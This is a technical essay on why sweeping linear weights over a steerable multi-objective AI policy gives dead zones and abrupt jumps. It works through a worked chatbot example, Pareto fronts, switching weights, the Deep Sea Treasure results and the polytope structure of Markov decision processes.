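# Jumps and dead zones when sweeping linear weights over a steerable policy

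## Weights, trade-off fronts and what a weight sweep does

A steerable policy is an AI model, or a family of models, whose behavior a person can adjust when using it by giving a weight to each of several objectives. An objective is a quality that is scored separately, such as thoroughness or brevity. With two objectives, a single number w, which a person could set with a slider, determines both weights: the first objective gets w and the second gets 1 − w.

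Suppose a chatbot has a slider that trades brevity for thoroughness, and four possible answers to a question. Each answer has a score for thoroughness and a score for brevity, with higher scores being better. Answer A scores (2, 9), B scores (6, 8), C scores (9, 3) and D scores (7, 5). The slider moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 0 and 0.1, the chatbot returns A. At 0.2, A and B tie, so it could return either. At the next four settings, from 0.3 to 0.6, it returns B, and from 0.7 to 1 it returns C. It never returns D, which seems odd because D looks like the compromise between B and C that a slider should offer.

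The settings from 0.3 to 0.6 lie in a dead zone, a range of weights over which the behavior changes little or not at all. Between 0.6 and 0.7 there is a jump, where thoroughness goes up by 3 points and brevity drops by 5 with no intermediate step. The chatbot is working correctly, since at every setting it returns the answer with the highest weighted score.

### Policies and their scores

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses it for whatever determines an agent's choice of action at each step. For a language model, the action is a piece of text, and the policy takes a prompt and produces a response. In the standard setup, which *Meta-Aligner* (2026) describes, each response gets a list of scores, called rewards, with one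 for each objective.

Some rewards are simple checks. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, gave models math problems along with two instructions about format, length or word use. They gave each response one score for whether the final number was right and another for the fraction of the instructions it followed. Helpfulness is harder to check by rule, so a second model usually scores it. *One Model for All* (2026) describes the usual way to train such a reward model. Developers collect pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred, then adjust the model until it tends to give the preferred response the higher score.

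Thoroughness and brevity are invented for the example, but they resemble objectives used in published work. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, scored a language model's math answers separately for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores for helpfulness and verbosity across a range of mixtures of the two.

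A whole policy can also have scores. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) average each reward over many prompts and over the responses a policy might give to them. These averages can behave quite differently from the scores for any single prompt. The definitions are the same for both, but a single prompt is easier to draw.

### What the weighted sum selects

Write r1 for a response's thoroughness and r2 for its brevity. Its weighted sum is

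w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2

and the policy returns the response for which this number is highest. At w = 0.4, answer B gets 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2. A gets 6.2, D gets 5.8 and C gets 5.4, so B comes back. Here is the same calculation for every setting:

| w | A | B | C | D | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | A |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 | A |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | A or B |
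| 0.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | B |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 5.8 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | B |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | B |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.4 | C |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 6.6 | C |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 | C |
| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | C |

The totals change with every step of the slider. For example, B's total falls from 7.4 to 6.8 as the slider moves from 0.3 to 0.6. But the person moving the slider sees only the answer with the highest total, which is B throughout that range.

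With more than two objectives, the weights are a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Roijers and colleagues compare them to prices. For example, a mine can run its equipment in different ways, each yielding a certain number of kilos of each mineral. The kilos are the scores, the day's prices are the weights, and the weighted sum is the total value of the minerals mined. When prices change slightly, the best way to run the mine often stays the same.

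### Dominance and the front

One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. For example, B dominates an answer scoring (5, 7) because B scores higher on both objectives. The responses that no other response dominates make up the front, or Pareto front. Switching from a response on the front to one that scores higher on one objective always lowers the score on another.

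All four answers are on the front. D is more thorough than A and B and briefer than C, so none of them dominates it. A person who wants a fairly thorough answer of moderate length could reasonably like D best.

The slider never produces D because D lies inside the convex hull of the four answers, which is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around their points on a graph. With thoroughness plotted to the right and brevity upward, A is high on the left, B is well to the right of A and only slightly lower, and C is far down on the right. D is between B and C horizontally, but below and to the left of the line joining them. The band therefore touches A, B and C but not D. At D's thoroughness of 7, the straight line from B to C has a brevity of about 6.3, and D has only 5.

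D has a higher weighted sum than B only if w is above 0.75, where its one extra point of thoroughness outweighs the three points of brevity it loses. It has a higher weighted sum than C only if w is below 0.5. No weight meets both conditions, so D never has the highest weighted sum.

The general argument is just as short. Take the point on the line from B to C directly above D. It lies a third of the way along, so at any weight its weighted sum is two thirds of B's plus one third of C's, and an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one. D is no more thorough than that point and less brief, so D cannot do better than the point, and the point cannot do better than whichever of B and C is ahead. (At w = 1, where brevity stops counting, D ties with the point, but C beats both.)

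Lu and colleagues describe the same fact using a moving surface, which for two objectives is a straight line. All the score pairs with the same weighted sum lie on one line, and the weight sets its tilt. As the line moves outward, toward higher scores, the last achievable point it touches is the one the policy returns. That last contact can be at a corner or along a whole edge, but not inside a dent.

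### Supported points, corners and flat segments

A supported point is a point on the front that has the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. A, B and C are supported. D is unsupported: it is on the front, but it lies inside the convex hull of the others and no weights select it. Mota, Paquete and Vanderpooten (2025), in *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, list this among the well-known properties of weighted sums. (They work with costs, where lower is better, as much of this literature does. Their pictures are mirror images of the one above.)

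A supported point is a corner if it is the sole winner for some weights, as A, B and C are. Not every supported point is a corner. Suppose the chatbot had a fifth answer, E, at (7.5, 5.5), exactly halfway along the line from B to C. E would be supported, because it would tie with B and C at the single weight where those two tie with each other, but it would lose to one of them at every other weight. A straight stretch of the front like this, where all the points tie at one exact weight, is called a flat segment. Bachtler, Fritz and Ruzika (2026), in *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points*, state that when there are finitely many options, an option is best at more than one weight if and only if it is a corner. They also give a small example in which every outcome lies on one line and only the two ends are corners, so moving a slider across the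 weights would in practice show only those two outcomes.

Whether it matters that the slider skips D depends on whether the policy may randomize. Suppose the chatbot gives answer B two times in three and answer C one time in three. Its average scores are then 7 for thoroughness and about 6.3 for brevity, so on average it is as thorough as D and briefer. Roijers and colleagues show that, for any policy, some mixture of neighboring corners matches or beats its average scores. If only averages matter, skipping D loses nothing. D is no longer on the front, which now includes the mixtures along the straight segments from A to B and from B to C.

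But each user gets either B or C, never the average, so a user who wanted something in between doesn't get it. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment as a case where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. In their mining example, one location yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields some of both but less in total. The owner prefers the third, perhaps because it keeps different clients at least partly happy. That preference is coherent, but no set of prices makes the third location the best choice. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the same point about language models, that changing the weights alone cannot recover policies where the front bends inward.

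Some fronts have no dents. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) assumes conditions that amount to a smooth front that curves outward everywhere, so each point on it can be reached with some weight. One way to meet those conditions is to penalize the policy for straying from a fixed reference model. No weight reaches D because of the shape of this particular set of options, and whether a given policy has a set shaped like this needs to be checked.

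### Running a sweep on a real policy

A weight sweep moves the weight from 0 to 1 in steps and records the results at each step. Karouzos and Aletras used w = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, the same eleven weights as in the table. At each weight they generated one response to every test prompt, scored it on both objectives and averaged the scores. For one of their models, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.5 raised average helpfulness from 5.501 to 5.586 and lowered average harmlessness from 8.622 to 8.487. Both changes are small and in the direction the user would expect, with nothing like the jump from B to C. However, averages over many prompts can hide substantial jumps on individual prompts.

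The chatbot in the example is ideal: it always finds the highest weighted sum. Developers can approximate it in several ways, and each distorts a sweep differently.

- They can train a separate model for each weight, as Karouzos and Aletras did for comparison at five settings, in which case moving the slider means switching models.
- They can train one network that takes the weight as an input: *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) simply writes it into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), while the main method of Karouzos and Aletras uses it to blend small add-on modules, one per objective.
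- They can train a specialist for each objective and merge the specialists' parameters in proportion to the weights.
- They can leave the parameters alone and mix at decoding time, while the model is writing, as *MATO* (2026) does by combining the scores for each possible next token according to the weights.

### What needs explaining

Moving a slider evenly can change behavior unevenly. Jiang and colleagues compare the weight to a dial that moves a point along the front at uneven speed. In some regions a slight turn moves the point far, and in others a large turn barely moves it. This happens even on their smooth fronts, where every point can be reached. The four answers are the extreme case, in which the point either stays still or jumps.

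This also affects people and systems that rely on the weights. Someone tuning a policy by hand has to choose a number, and Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that such numbers are hard to specify and interpret. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and enters weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but may still get a policy that behaves differently from what they intended.

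Other systems work in reverse, estimating a person's weights from the choices that person makes. Ceyhan traces a version of this idea to 1976, and Kim and colleagues describe recent work that applies it to users of language models, using comparisons between pairs of responses. These systems also have to deal with dead zones. A user who is happy with answer B may have the slider at 0.3 or 0.6, since both settings give that answer.

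## Why a wide range of weights selects the same behavior

The table uses steps of 0.1, so it gives only the approximate ends of B's dead zone. Calculating the exact ends from the scores also shows why the zone is so wide.

### The switching weight

Compare two answers on the front, moving from the less thorough one to the more thorough one. Thoroughness goes up by some amount, Δ1, and brevity goes down by some amount, Δ2. In the weighted sum, the gain is worth w·Δ1 and the loss costs (1 − w)·Δ2. The answers tie when the two cancel out:

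w·Δ1 = (1 − w)·Δ2

Solving for w gives the switching weight:

w* = Δ2 / (Δ1 + Δ2)

Below w* the less thorough answer has the higher sum, and above it the more thorough one does. From A to B, thoroughness rises by 4 and brevity falls by 1, so w* is 1/5, or 0.2. From B to C, thoroughness rises by 3 and brevity falls by 5, so w* is 5/8, or 0.625. A therefore wins from 0 to 0.2, B from 0.2 to 0.625 and C from 0.625 to 1. (At exactly 0.2 or 0.625, the result depends on how the policy breaks ties.)

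The formula gives a switching weight for any pair of answers, but many of these ties don't affect which answer is selected, because another answer scores higher. For instance, B and D tie at 0.75, where C is already ahead of both. Bachtler and colleagues prove the general rule for costs. In terms of scores, an answer's dead zone starts at the highest of its switching weights with answers that do worse on the first objective, and ends at the lowest of its switching weights with answers that do better. Only A does worse than B, so B's zone starts at their switching weight, 0.2. C and D do better, with switching weights of 0.625 and 0.75, so the zone ends at 0.625, where C replaces B.

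D is never selected, though its weighted sum comes within 0.5 of the highest. Its sum is 5 + 2w and B's is 8 − 2w, so D trails B by 3 − 4w. That gap shrinks as w increases, reaching 0.5 at w = 0.625, where C overtakes B. Beyond that weight, D trails C by 4w − 2, which grows with w.

If both of D's scores were 0.6 higher, at (7.6, 5.6), D would be a corner with a dead zone for weights from 0.6 to 0.65. A slider with steps of 0.1 would still rarely select D.

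### What the width of a dead zone depends on

The formula depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, which is the steepness of the segment between two corners. From A to B, the front loses a quarter of a point of brevity for each point of thoroughness gained, and from B to C it loses five thirds of a point. B's zone is wide because the front gets much steeper there. At the improved D, the steepness would rise only from 1.5 to about 1.86, so its zone would be narrow.

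On the graph of scores, each weight w corresponds to an arrow from B that goes w to the right and 1 − w up. The policy returns whichever answer lies farthest in the arrow's direction. The arrow is perpendicular to the segment from A to B at w = 0.2, and to the segment from B to C at w = 0.625. The directions in between, for which the policy returns B, make up the normal cone at B. The angle of this cone equals the angle by which the front turns at B, which is 45 degrees.

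As the slider goes from 0 to 1, the arrow turns through 90 degrees, from straight up to straight right. A is selected over 14 of those degrees, B over 45 and C over 31, which correspond to weight intervals of length 0.2, 0.425 and 0.375. Every two-objective front divides the same 90 degrees among its corners, so a front with few corners must have some wide dead zones.

The width of a behavior's zone depends partly on the other options, so a wide zone doesn't show that the behavior is important or that most people want it. If a developer removes C from the options, B stays the same, but its zone then runs from 0.2 to 0.75. D, which no weight could select before, is selected at every weight above 0.75.

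Changing the units has an even larger effect. If the developer scores thoroughness out of 100 instead of 10, A, B and C get 20, 60 and 90. The switching weights drop to about 0.024 and 0.143, which leaves B with 12 percent of the slider and C with 86 percent, even though the answers and their readers haven't changed.

The width of a behavior's zone also doesn't measure how many users want that behavior. If most users want something near w = 0.8, C is the most popular behavior, even though its original zone is narrower than B's.

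### The best achievable sum as a curve

A graph of the weighted sum against w also shows the dead zones. Each answer is a straight line that starts at its brevity score on the left edge, where only brevity counts, and ends at its thoroughness score on the right edge. A's line falls from 9 to 2, B's falls from 8 to 6, C's rises from 3 to 9 and D's rises from 5 to 7.

The best achievable sum at each weight is the height of whichever line is on top:

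| Range of w | Answer on top | Best weighted sum | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A | 9 − 7w | −7 |
| 0.2 to 0.625 | B | 8 − 2w | −2 |
| 0.625 to 1 | C | 3 + 6w | +6 |

The curve starts at 9, falls to 7.6 at the first switching weight and 6.75 at the second, then climbs back to 9. Roijers and colleagues point out that such a curve is always convex (it only bends upward) and made of straight pieces. Each piece is a dead zone, and the curve bends at the switching weights. D's line is below the curve at every weight.

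The slope of each piece is the selected answer's thoroughness minus its brevity, so at each bend it increases by Δ1 + Δ2, the denominator of the switching-weight formula. The increase is 5 at the first bend and 8 at the second.

The best sum is convex in the weight, so its value halfway between two weights can't exceed the average of its values at those two weights. This is because the best answer at the halfway weight has a sum there equal to the average of its own sums at the two outer weights, and the best sum at each outer weight is at least as high as that answer's sum.

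A policy that makes a long series of decisions generally doesn't respond more smoothly than in the simple case of four fixed answers. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) prove that the best weighted value is still convex and piecewise linear in a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent whose actions affect the situations it faces later. This holds even though the agent may randomize, which gives it infinitely many policies to choose from.

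The lowest point of the curve gives the best guarantee for the worse-off objective. In the example, that point is 6.75, at w = 0.625. A chatbot that gives B three times in four and C one time in four averages 6.75 on both objectives, and no other mixture gets both averages higher. But setting the slider to 0.625 is not enough to produce this mixture, because the chatbot may return only B, whose lower score is 6, or only C, whose lower score is 3.

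### Three objectives

With three objectives, the weights are a point in a triangle instead of a position on a slider. Each corner puts all the weight on one objective. Suppose we also score the chatbot on friendliness, and A, B and C each get 5 while D gets 8.

Along the edge where friendliness has no weight, A, B and C still switch at the same weights as before. D first ties with B and C, at a weighted sum of 6.5, when the weights are 1/7 on friendliness, about 0.54 on thoroughness and about 0.32 on brevity. As friendliness gains more weight, D's region widens until it fills the friendliness corner of the triangle. No weight could select D before friendliness was added, but it now has the largest region. It covers about 45 percent of the triangle's area, compared with 21 percent for B, 18 for C and 15 for A.

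The regions are polygons, because any two answers with different scores tie along a straight line if they tie at all. Here D's region has five sides and the other three have four each. Mathematicians call such a division a weight set decomposition. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves that, for any number of objectives, the regions are convex, have flat sides, together cover all the weights and overlap only along shared faces. The proofs assume that every weight has a best option, that there are finitely many corners and that a technical condition holds. Researchers already relied on these results, but earlier proofs covered narrower cases and some had technical flaws.

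Only corners have regions of full dimension, meaning a length on a slider, an area in the triangle or a volume with four objectives. A supported point that is not a corner is an average of several corners, and Bachtler shows that its region is the overlap of theirs. For example, an answer halfway between B and C on all three scores would win only on the border between their regions, where it ties with both. Weights picked at random from the triangle will practically never fall on that border.

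Adding a third objective removes the order of the corners. On a slider, B has one neighbor on each side, but in the triangle its region borders those of A, C and D, so the next behavior depends on which direction the user moves the weights.

Finding the corners also gets harder. *A Simple and Efficient Dichotomic Search Algorithm* (Przybylski, Klamroth and Lacour, 2019) gives a small example with three costs. Minimizing each cost on its own yields three solutions, with costs of (11, 11, 14), (15, 9, 17) and (19, 14, 10). A fourth solution, with costs of (13, 16, 11), does not minimize any single cost, but it has the lowest weighted sum of the four when the weights are in the proportion 1 : 1 : 3.

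### How many corners to expect

On a two-objective slider, the average width of a dead zone is one divided by the number of corners, so a slider with fewer corners is coarser.

Some problems have many corners. Przybylski and colleagues counted them in randomly generated assignment problems, which match workers to jobs at the lowest cost. With 10 workers and 10 jobs, there are about 3.6 million possible matchings. An average of 37 of the resulting cost combinations were corners when there were three costs, and 128 when there were four. With 100 workers, 100 jobs and three costs, the average was 3,824, so the average region takes up less than 0.03 percent of the triangle. A policy built from that many separate choices could have dead zones too small to notice.

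The corners may still be a small part of the front. Przybylski and colleagues note that most solutions on the front may be unsupported in integer problems, where the choices are whole units such as one worker per job. They give no ratio, and the unsupported share depends heavily on the type of problem. In linear programs, where quantities can vary continuously, every solution on the front is supported.

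Bachtler and colleagues describe another case in which corners are scarce. In the problem of connecting a network with the cheapest set of links, the number of points on the front can grow exponentially with the size of the network. But they can compute all the corners in polynomial time, so the number of corners grows far more slowly.

How much a user loses by having only corners depends on whether the objectives are minimized or maximized. Bachtler proves that when two positive objectives are minimized, every option has a supported counterpart that is at least as good on one objective and at most twice as high on the other. No such guarantee holds for maximization. If two extreme answers score (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), a compromise scoring (4.9, 4.9) is unsupported, because an even mixture of the extremes averages 5.05 on both objectives. But a user who has to settle for one of the extremes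 scores only 0.1 on one objective, which is 1/49 of the compromise's score.

A chatbot can also generate n candidate answers, score them all and return the one with the highest weighted sum. Alfréd Rényi and Rolf Sulanke proved in 1963 that if the two scores behave like random draws from a bell curve, the number of corners of the convex hull grows, on average, only as the square root of log n. Going from 16 candidates to 256 doubles the logarithm, so by this rule it multiplies the number of corners by the square root of 2, or about 1.4.

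Only part of the hull faces toward higher scores, so the front has even fewer corners. For independent scores with equal spread, the front averages about 2.6 corners with 16 candidates and 3.5 with 256, so sixteen times as many candidates add roughly one more behavior to the slider. The front has more corners if thorough answers tend to be long, because one score then tends to fall as the other rises. Even in the extreme case, the average for 256 candidates is only about six.

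These figures depend on the points following a bell curve. For points spread evenly over a disk, Rényi and Sulanke found that the number of corners on the hull grows as the cube root of n, which would multiply that number by about 2.5.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world that Peter Vamplew and colleagues devised to test multi-objective learning, is the best-known demonstration of how few behaviors a weighted sum can find. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the setup. A submarine starts in the top left of a 10-by-11 grid and can reach 60 of the cells. Each move subtracts one point from the time score, and reaching a treasure earns that treasure's value. The values have varied between publications, but the usual version has ten treasures, worth from 1 to 124, with the more valuable ones farther away.

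The fastest route to each treasure is on the front, so there are ten optimal trade-offs. But the front bends inward between its two ends, a shape this literature calls concave. Its only corners are the two ends, which represent taking the nearest treasure and going all the way to the most valuable one.

In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested eleven evenly spaced weights with a learning agent. The weighted sum found two of the ten optimal policies. Seven neighboring weights led to one policy, and the remaining four led to the second. Results stopped changing after about 100 rounds of training and were the same in all 50 trials, so more training would not have helped.

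The switching-weight formula predicts this split. The agent discounted later rewards by 10 percent per step, which shrinks the treasure of 124, reached on step 19, to 18.61 and the time penalty for the trip from 19 to about 8.64. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and has a time penalty of 1. Switching to it therefore reduces the time penalty by 7.64 and the treasure value by 17.61, so the switching weight on time is 17.61 / (17.61 + 7.64), or just under 0.7. The seven settings from 0 to 0.6 send the submarine to the far treasure, and the four from 0.7 to 1 send it to the near one. Without discounting, the routes and treasures would be the same, but the switching weight would be about 0.87 and the split would be nine to two.

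Van Moffaert and colleagues proposed replacing the weighted sum with a Chebyshev function, which judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can select points inside a dent. It found eight of the ten policies. They also tried a harder, three-objective task in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. The weighted sum found 25 policies that were not dominated by any other policy it found, compared with 470 on the known front. That count is weaker evidence about geometry, because the agent never learned to escape the valley under most of the 64 weight settings.

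Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the comparison in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), using environments with a finite set of situations and actions. On Deep Sea Treasure, the weighted sum again produced only the two extreme policies across eleven weights. The Chebyshev function did much worse than in 2013, ending with three. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without using weights, found nine of the ten.

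Hypervolume, a common quality measure, is the area of score combinations that a set of policies matches or beats, counted from a fixed reference point. The two extreme policies together scored 777.66, or 97 percent of the full front's 801.84. A developer who checked only this number would wrongly conclude that the weighted sum had covered the front almost perfectly.

Shah and Jeewa also tested a second environment, Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of shapes. With 64 combinations of weights, the weighted sum found 14 distinct solutions according to their text, or 12 according to their table. This time it found more than the Chebyshev function did. Nobody knows the true front of Four-Room, so the experiment can't distinguish weights that share a dead zone from training runs that failed to find the best policy. Training failures are plausible, since both methods found some solutions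 partway through training and then lost them.

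## Why the behavior switches abruptly at some weights

With the slider at 0.62, the chatbot returns B, which scores (6, 8). At 0.63 it returns C, which scores (9, 3). The switch happens at a weight of 0.625. The size of the change depends on the distance between B and C on the graph of scores, not on how far the user moved the slider.

### The size of a jump

The jump from B to C adds 3 points of thoroughness and takes away 5 of brevity, so the segment between the two corners is √34, or about 5.8, points long. The jump from A to B adds 4 points of thoroughness and takes away 1 of brevity, so that segment is about 4.1 points long. A segment's steepness determines the weight at which the jump happens, and its length determines how big the jump is. If C scored (7.5, 5.5), halfway along the current segment, the chatbot would still switch at a weight of 0.625, but the jump would be half as long.

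Behavior doesn't change inside a dead zone, so all the change in a sweep happens at the jumps. As the weight goes from 0 to 1, thoroughness rises by 7 points and brevity falls by 6, and with three corners this happens in only two jumps. Extra corners make the jumps smaller, but they only help a user whose slider can stop at a weight that selects them. The improved D, at (7.6, 5.6), would split the jump from B to C into two of similar size, but a slider with steps of 0.1 would usually skip it.

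The chatbot switches to a very different answer for a tiny gain in the weighted sum, which changes continuously. B and C both have a weighted sum of 6.75 at the switching weight, w = 0.625. Above that weight, C leads by 8 × (w − 0.625), which is only 0.04 at w = 0.63.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version of this contrast. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. There is no such limit on how much the policy that achieves this value can change. Wherever two actions tie for best, Xu constructs arbitrarily small changes to the rewards that make either one the only best action. Randomizing evenly between the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because any change that breaks the tie, however small, shifts half of the probability at once.

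However, a tiny change in the weights can't make an action best if it was clearly worse before. At w = 0.625, B and C tie for best. Just below that weight only B is best, and just above it only C is. A is never best near this weight because it trails by more than two points. A jump can therefore change thoroughness and brevity a lot, but only between answers whose weighted sums are almost equal.

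Xu applies this to language models by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The instability comes from taking a maximum over a discrete set of tokens, so a better-behaved reward function doesn't remove it.

Small scoring errors matter near a switching weight and hardly anywhere else. If the scoring model overrates C's thoroughness by 0.3, the switching weight drops from 0.625 to about 0.602, and a user at 0.61 gets C instead of B. A user at 0.4 gets the same result as before, since C is still well behind.

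### Flat segments and ties

Randomizing looks like an obvious way to fill in the jump. Suppose the chatbot returns C with probability p and B the rest of the time. Its average scores are then 6 + 3p for thoroughness and 8 − 5p for brevity, which pass through every point between B and C as p goes from 0 to 1. The average weighted sum is

8 − 2w + p·(8w − 5)

Below w = 0.625, the bracket is negative, so the best choice is p = 0 and the chatbot always returns B. Above 0.625, the bracket is positive, and the chatbot always returns C. At exactly 0.625, the bracket is zero, so B, C and all the mixtures tie.

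The segment from B to C is therefore flat, and a user who wants C one time in three can't request that with the slider.

At a weight of exactly 0.625, the chatbot's behavior can vary because it depends on how the software breaks ties. A program that keeps the first maximum it finds returns B if B comes first in its list. A program that flips a fair coin averages (7.5, 5.5). A trained policy may end up anywhere on the segment, depending on where it started and on the noise in its training.

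### Why decision processes have flat segments

Without an added penalty or bonus, an agent that makes many decisions has the same kind of corners and flat segments as the four fixed answers, even if it is allowed to randomize.

To see why, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state over the long run. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, write down the conditions that these frequencies have to meet:

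- No frequency is negative.
- All the frequencies add up to one.
- The agent enters each state as often as it is in that state.

These conditions are all linear, and there are finitely many of them if the sets of states and actions are finite. The frequencies that satisfy them form a convex polytope, which generalizes a convex polygon to any number of dimensions. Its corners correspond to the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

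An agent's average score on an objective is the sum of each frequency times the score for that action in that state. This sum is also linear in the frequencies, so the polytope of frequencies maps to a polytope of achievable scores, much as a solid with flat faces casts a shadow with straight edges. Every corner of the score polytope comes from a corner of the frequency polytope, though some corners of the frequency polytope may land inside the score polytope. Li, Ju and Shroff (2025) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the same structure holds when the agent discounts later rewards, if it has some chance of starting in each state.

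A weighted sum is linear too, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. It reaches that maximum along a whole edge or face only if the weight vector is exactly perpendicular to that edge or face. For two objectives, the front is a chain of straight segments. Each corner is optimal for a range of weights, while the points between two neighboring corners are optimal at only one weight.

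Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the achievable returns form a convex shape as long as the policy may randomize at each step. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the shape was irregular, and that weighted sums find so few policies because they miss the points inside its dents. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, the eight treasures in the middle are on the front only if the submarine's policy has to be deterministic. If it may randomize, mixtures of the two extreme policies do better on average.

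Every point on the front of such a process maximizes the weighted sum for some weight. This is less useful in practice than it seems, because most points are on flat segments.

### A process with two states

Lu, Herman and Yu illustrate the problem with a process that has two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a0 and a1. Each action earns a reward for each of the two objectives:

| State | Reward for a0 | Reward for a1 |
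|---|---|---|
| s0 | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| s1 | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to stay in its current state or move to the other one. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. An agent that starts in s0 therefore has an expected total return of 1.5 times its reward in s0 plus 0.5 times its reward in s1.

There are four deterministic policies. Their returns from s0, and the weights on the first objective that select them, follow from these rewards:

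| Action in s0 | Action in s1 | Return | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | a1 | (4, 8.5) | 0 to 1/6 |
| a0 | a0 | (6.5, 8) | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| a1 | a0 | (12.5, 2) | 1/2 to 1 |
| a1 | a1 | (10, 2.5) | none |

Much as with the four answers, three of the policies are corners of the front, and the fourth does worse than some mixtures of them. The fourth policy gets 10 on the first objective and 2.5 on the second, while a mixture of the second and third policies that also gets 10 on the first objective gets 4.5 on the second.

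In this process, each switching weight is the weight at which the two actions in a single state have equal weighted rewards. This happens at w = 1/6 for s1 and w = 1/2 for s0. At w = 1/2, the agent can randomize between the actions in s0 in any proportion without changing its weighted return of 7.25. Choosing them with equal probability gives returns of (9.5, 5), and other probabilities give the other points on the line between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2).

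Lu, Herman and Yu give two reasons why algorithms that use weighted sums find so little of the front. First, most of these algorithms favor deterministic policies. This is harmless with a single objective, because some deterministic policy is always optimal, but with several objectives almost every point on the front requires randomizing. Second, nearly all weights select a corner, and the few that don't are exactly perpendicular to a segment. A developer doesn't normally know these weights in advance, and a tiny rounding error in one of them leads back to a corner. Even with exact weights, the algorithm returns an arbitrary point on the segment, because all of its points have the same weighted sum.

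I find the numerical reason the more important one for a person using a slider. Making an algorithm willing to randomize does nothing by itself, because at all but a few weights the best policy is still a single corner. (Lu, Herman and Yu solve both problems by adding a concave term to the reward, which works much like the penalty in the next section.)

The jumps can also make training harder. A network that takes the weight as an input has to learn a function that is constant over long ranges and then changes suddenly, and neural networks fit smooth functions more easily. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource allocation test problems, provides some evidence by comparing a problem that has a smooth objective with three that have the same underlying structure but sharp changes in reward. The trained policies varied much more on the sharp problems and approximated the front less well.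 The paper's explanation is that a smooth input gives little help in predicting large jumps between neighboring points. This is plausible, but at least one of the three problems also gave no reward until production passed a threshold, which makes learning difficult for a different reason.

### How one changed action can move the result so far

In the two-state process, the policies on either side of a jump differ in only one state. The agent changes its action in s1 at w = 1/6 and in s0 at w = 1/2. Li and colleagues prove that policies at neighboring corners differ in only one state in almost every process with finitely many states and actions.

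The argument relies on the edge between two neighboring corners being straight. Any point on that edge is the return of a policy that blends the two corner policies by randomizing between their actions wherever they differ. The returns of these blends form a straight line if the policies differ in one state, but almost always form a curve if they differ in two or more, and a curve can't be an edge of a polytope.

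"Almost always" means that the exceptions have probability zero if one draws the rewards and transition probabilities at random from a continuous range. They are easy to construct by hand, though. If a1 in s1 earned (5, 6) instead of (5, 2), both states would switch actions at w = 1/2, and the selection would go directly from (4, 10.5) to (12.5, 2). Designers of test environments tend to choose round numbers and symmetrical rewards, so I expect such coincidences to be more common in those environments than the theorem suggests.

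The result makes corners much easier to find. A process with 8 states and 7 actions has about 5.8 million deterministic policies, but only 48 of them differ from a given policy in a single state. Li and colleagues' algorithm solves the process for one set of weights, then moves from corner to corner, checking only the policies that differ from the current one in a single state. It found every face of the front in all the small processes where they could compare it with an exhaustive search.

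One reason policies with nearly identical instructions can have such different results is that the agent repeats its choices. In s0, changing from a0 to a1 changes the immediate reward by (4, −4), but it changes the return from s0 by (6, −6), because the agent can expect to come back to s0. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the return would change by (202, −202) at the same switching weight, although all the returns in the process would also be about 50 times larger.

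Lu, Herman and Yu prove that changing the action in one state moves the returns from all starting states in the same direction, but moves them less when the agent takes longer to reach that state. From s1, the same change moves the return by only (2, −2).

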